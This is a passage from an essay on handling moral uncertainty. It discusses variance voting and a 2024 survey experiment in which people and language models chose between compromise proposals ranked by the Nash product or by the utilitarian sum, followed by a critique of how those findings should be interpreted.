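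Ecoffet and Lehman propose "variance voting" as an alternative, which is MEC with variances equalised over the situations the agent expects to meet. It reached compromises and responded to stakes. But adding a "doomsday" action that no theory would choose made the agent less willing to divert the trolley, a familiar problem with dominated options. They expect no method to have every attractive property, and the best choice to vary with the theories and the task.

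### Experiments on compromise

Philosophers who compare these rules mostly consult their own intuitions about a few cases. For *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead surveyed adults in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and had to pick the "best compromise". The proposals would save the groups money, waiting time or travel time, or lengthen their lives.

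In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another would cut it by $51 for all three groups. The first has the larger total savings, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the option with the highest sum had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the highest product had the largest volume, or both. The first two rows of the table count answers to scenarios in which the two rules selected different proposals. The last row is a check using scenarios in which both rules selected the same proposal.

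| | Area chart | Volume chart | Both charts | No chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the Nash option | 165 of 216 | 145 of 216 | 158 of 216 | 116 of 216 |
| Chose the utilitarian option | 26 of 216 | 38 of 216 | 24 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| Chose the option both rules favoured | 97 of 132 | 85 of 132 | 100 of 132 | 56 of 132 |

Participants clearly preferred the product, most strongly with the area chart, which should have helped the sum. The answers given without a chart are less reliable, because participants picked the option that both rules favoured only 42% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Participants also preferred the product when Moore and colleagues compared it with maximin and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality.

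Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, the strongest performer, favoured the product even more than people did. But in the scenarios built from the numbers 1, 51 and 101, it often failed to choose the option that both rules favoured, and in most conditions it did no better than guessing. Smaller models were closer to chance throughout. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

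The rules disagree less often in practice than the experiment might suggest. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in one, 3 of 291 (1.0%) in another and 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) in the third.

How strongly the human answers support the Nash product depends on how participants interpreted the numbers. The experiment counted each dollar or day as one unit of utility, but participants who assumed that the first dollars matter most may have been adding utilities. If utility is the square root of the saving, the even proposal also has the higher sum, 21.4 to 21.1. If utility is the logarithm of the saving, the sum of utilities always ranks proposals the same way as the product of savings. Asking for a "compromise" may also have steered people towards even outcomes more than asking for the best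 proposal would have.

The larger difficulty is that these were groups of people. A group that saves $1 while its neighbours save $101 has reason to complain, and participants may have been responding to that. For an agent with three equally credible hypotheses, the same numbers make the uneven option a two-thirds chance of achieving 101 and a one-third chance of achieving 1, against a certain 51. Some people would still choose the certain 51, but out of caution rather than fairness, because nobody is left out if the gamble fails.

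Moore and colleagues suggest using their method to study conflicts within one person, such as a diner who wants a burger but worries about animals. A useful version would present the same numbers as benefits to three groups, as values under three moral views, and as results under three factual possibilities. If people chose the product for groups but the sum for moral views, the present findings would not support bargaining between hypotheses. If they chose the product for both moral views and facts, that would fit Greaves's suspicion that the wish to hedge has little to do with morality. Even if they chose the product for moral views alone, that would show only that the rule matches common intuitions, and people who share an intuition about splitting a donation can still be wrong about how to act on their doubts.
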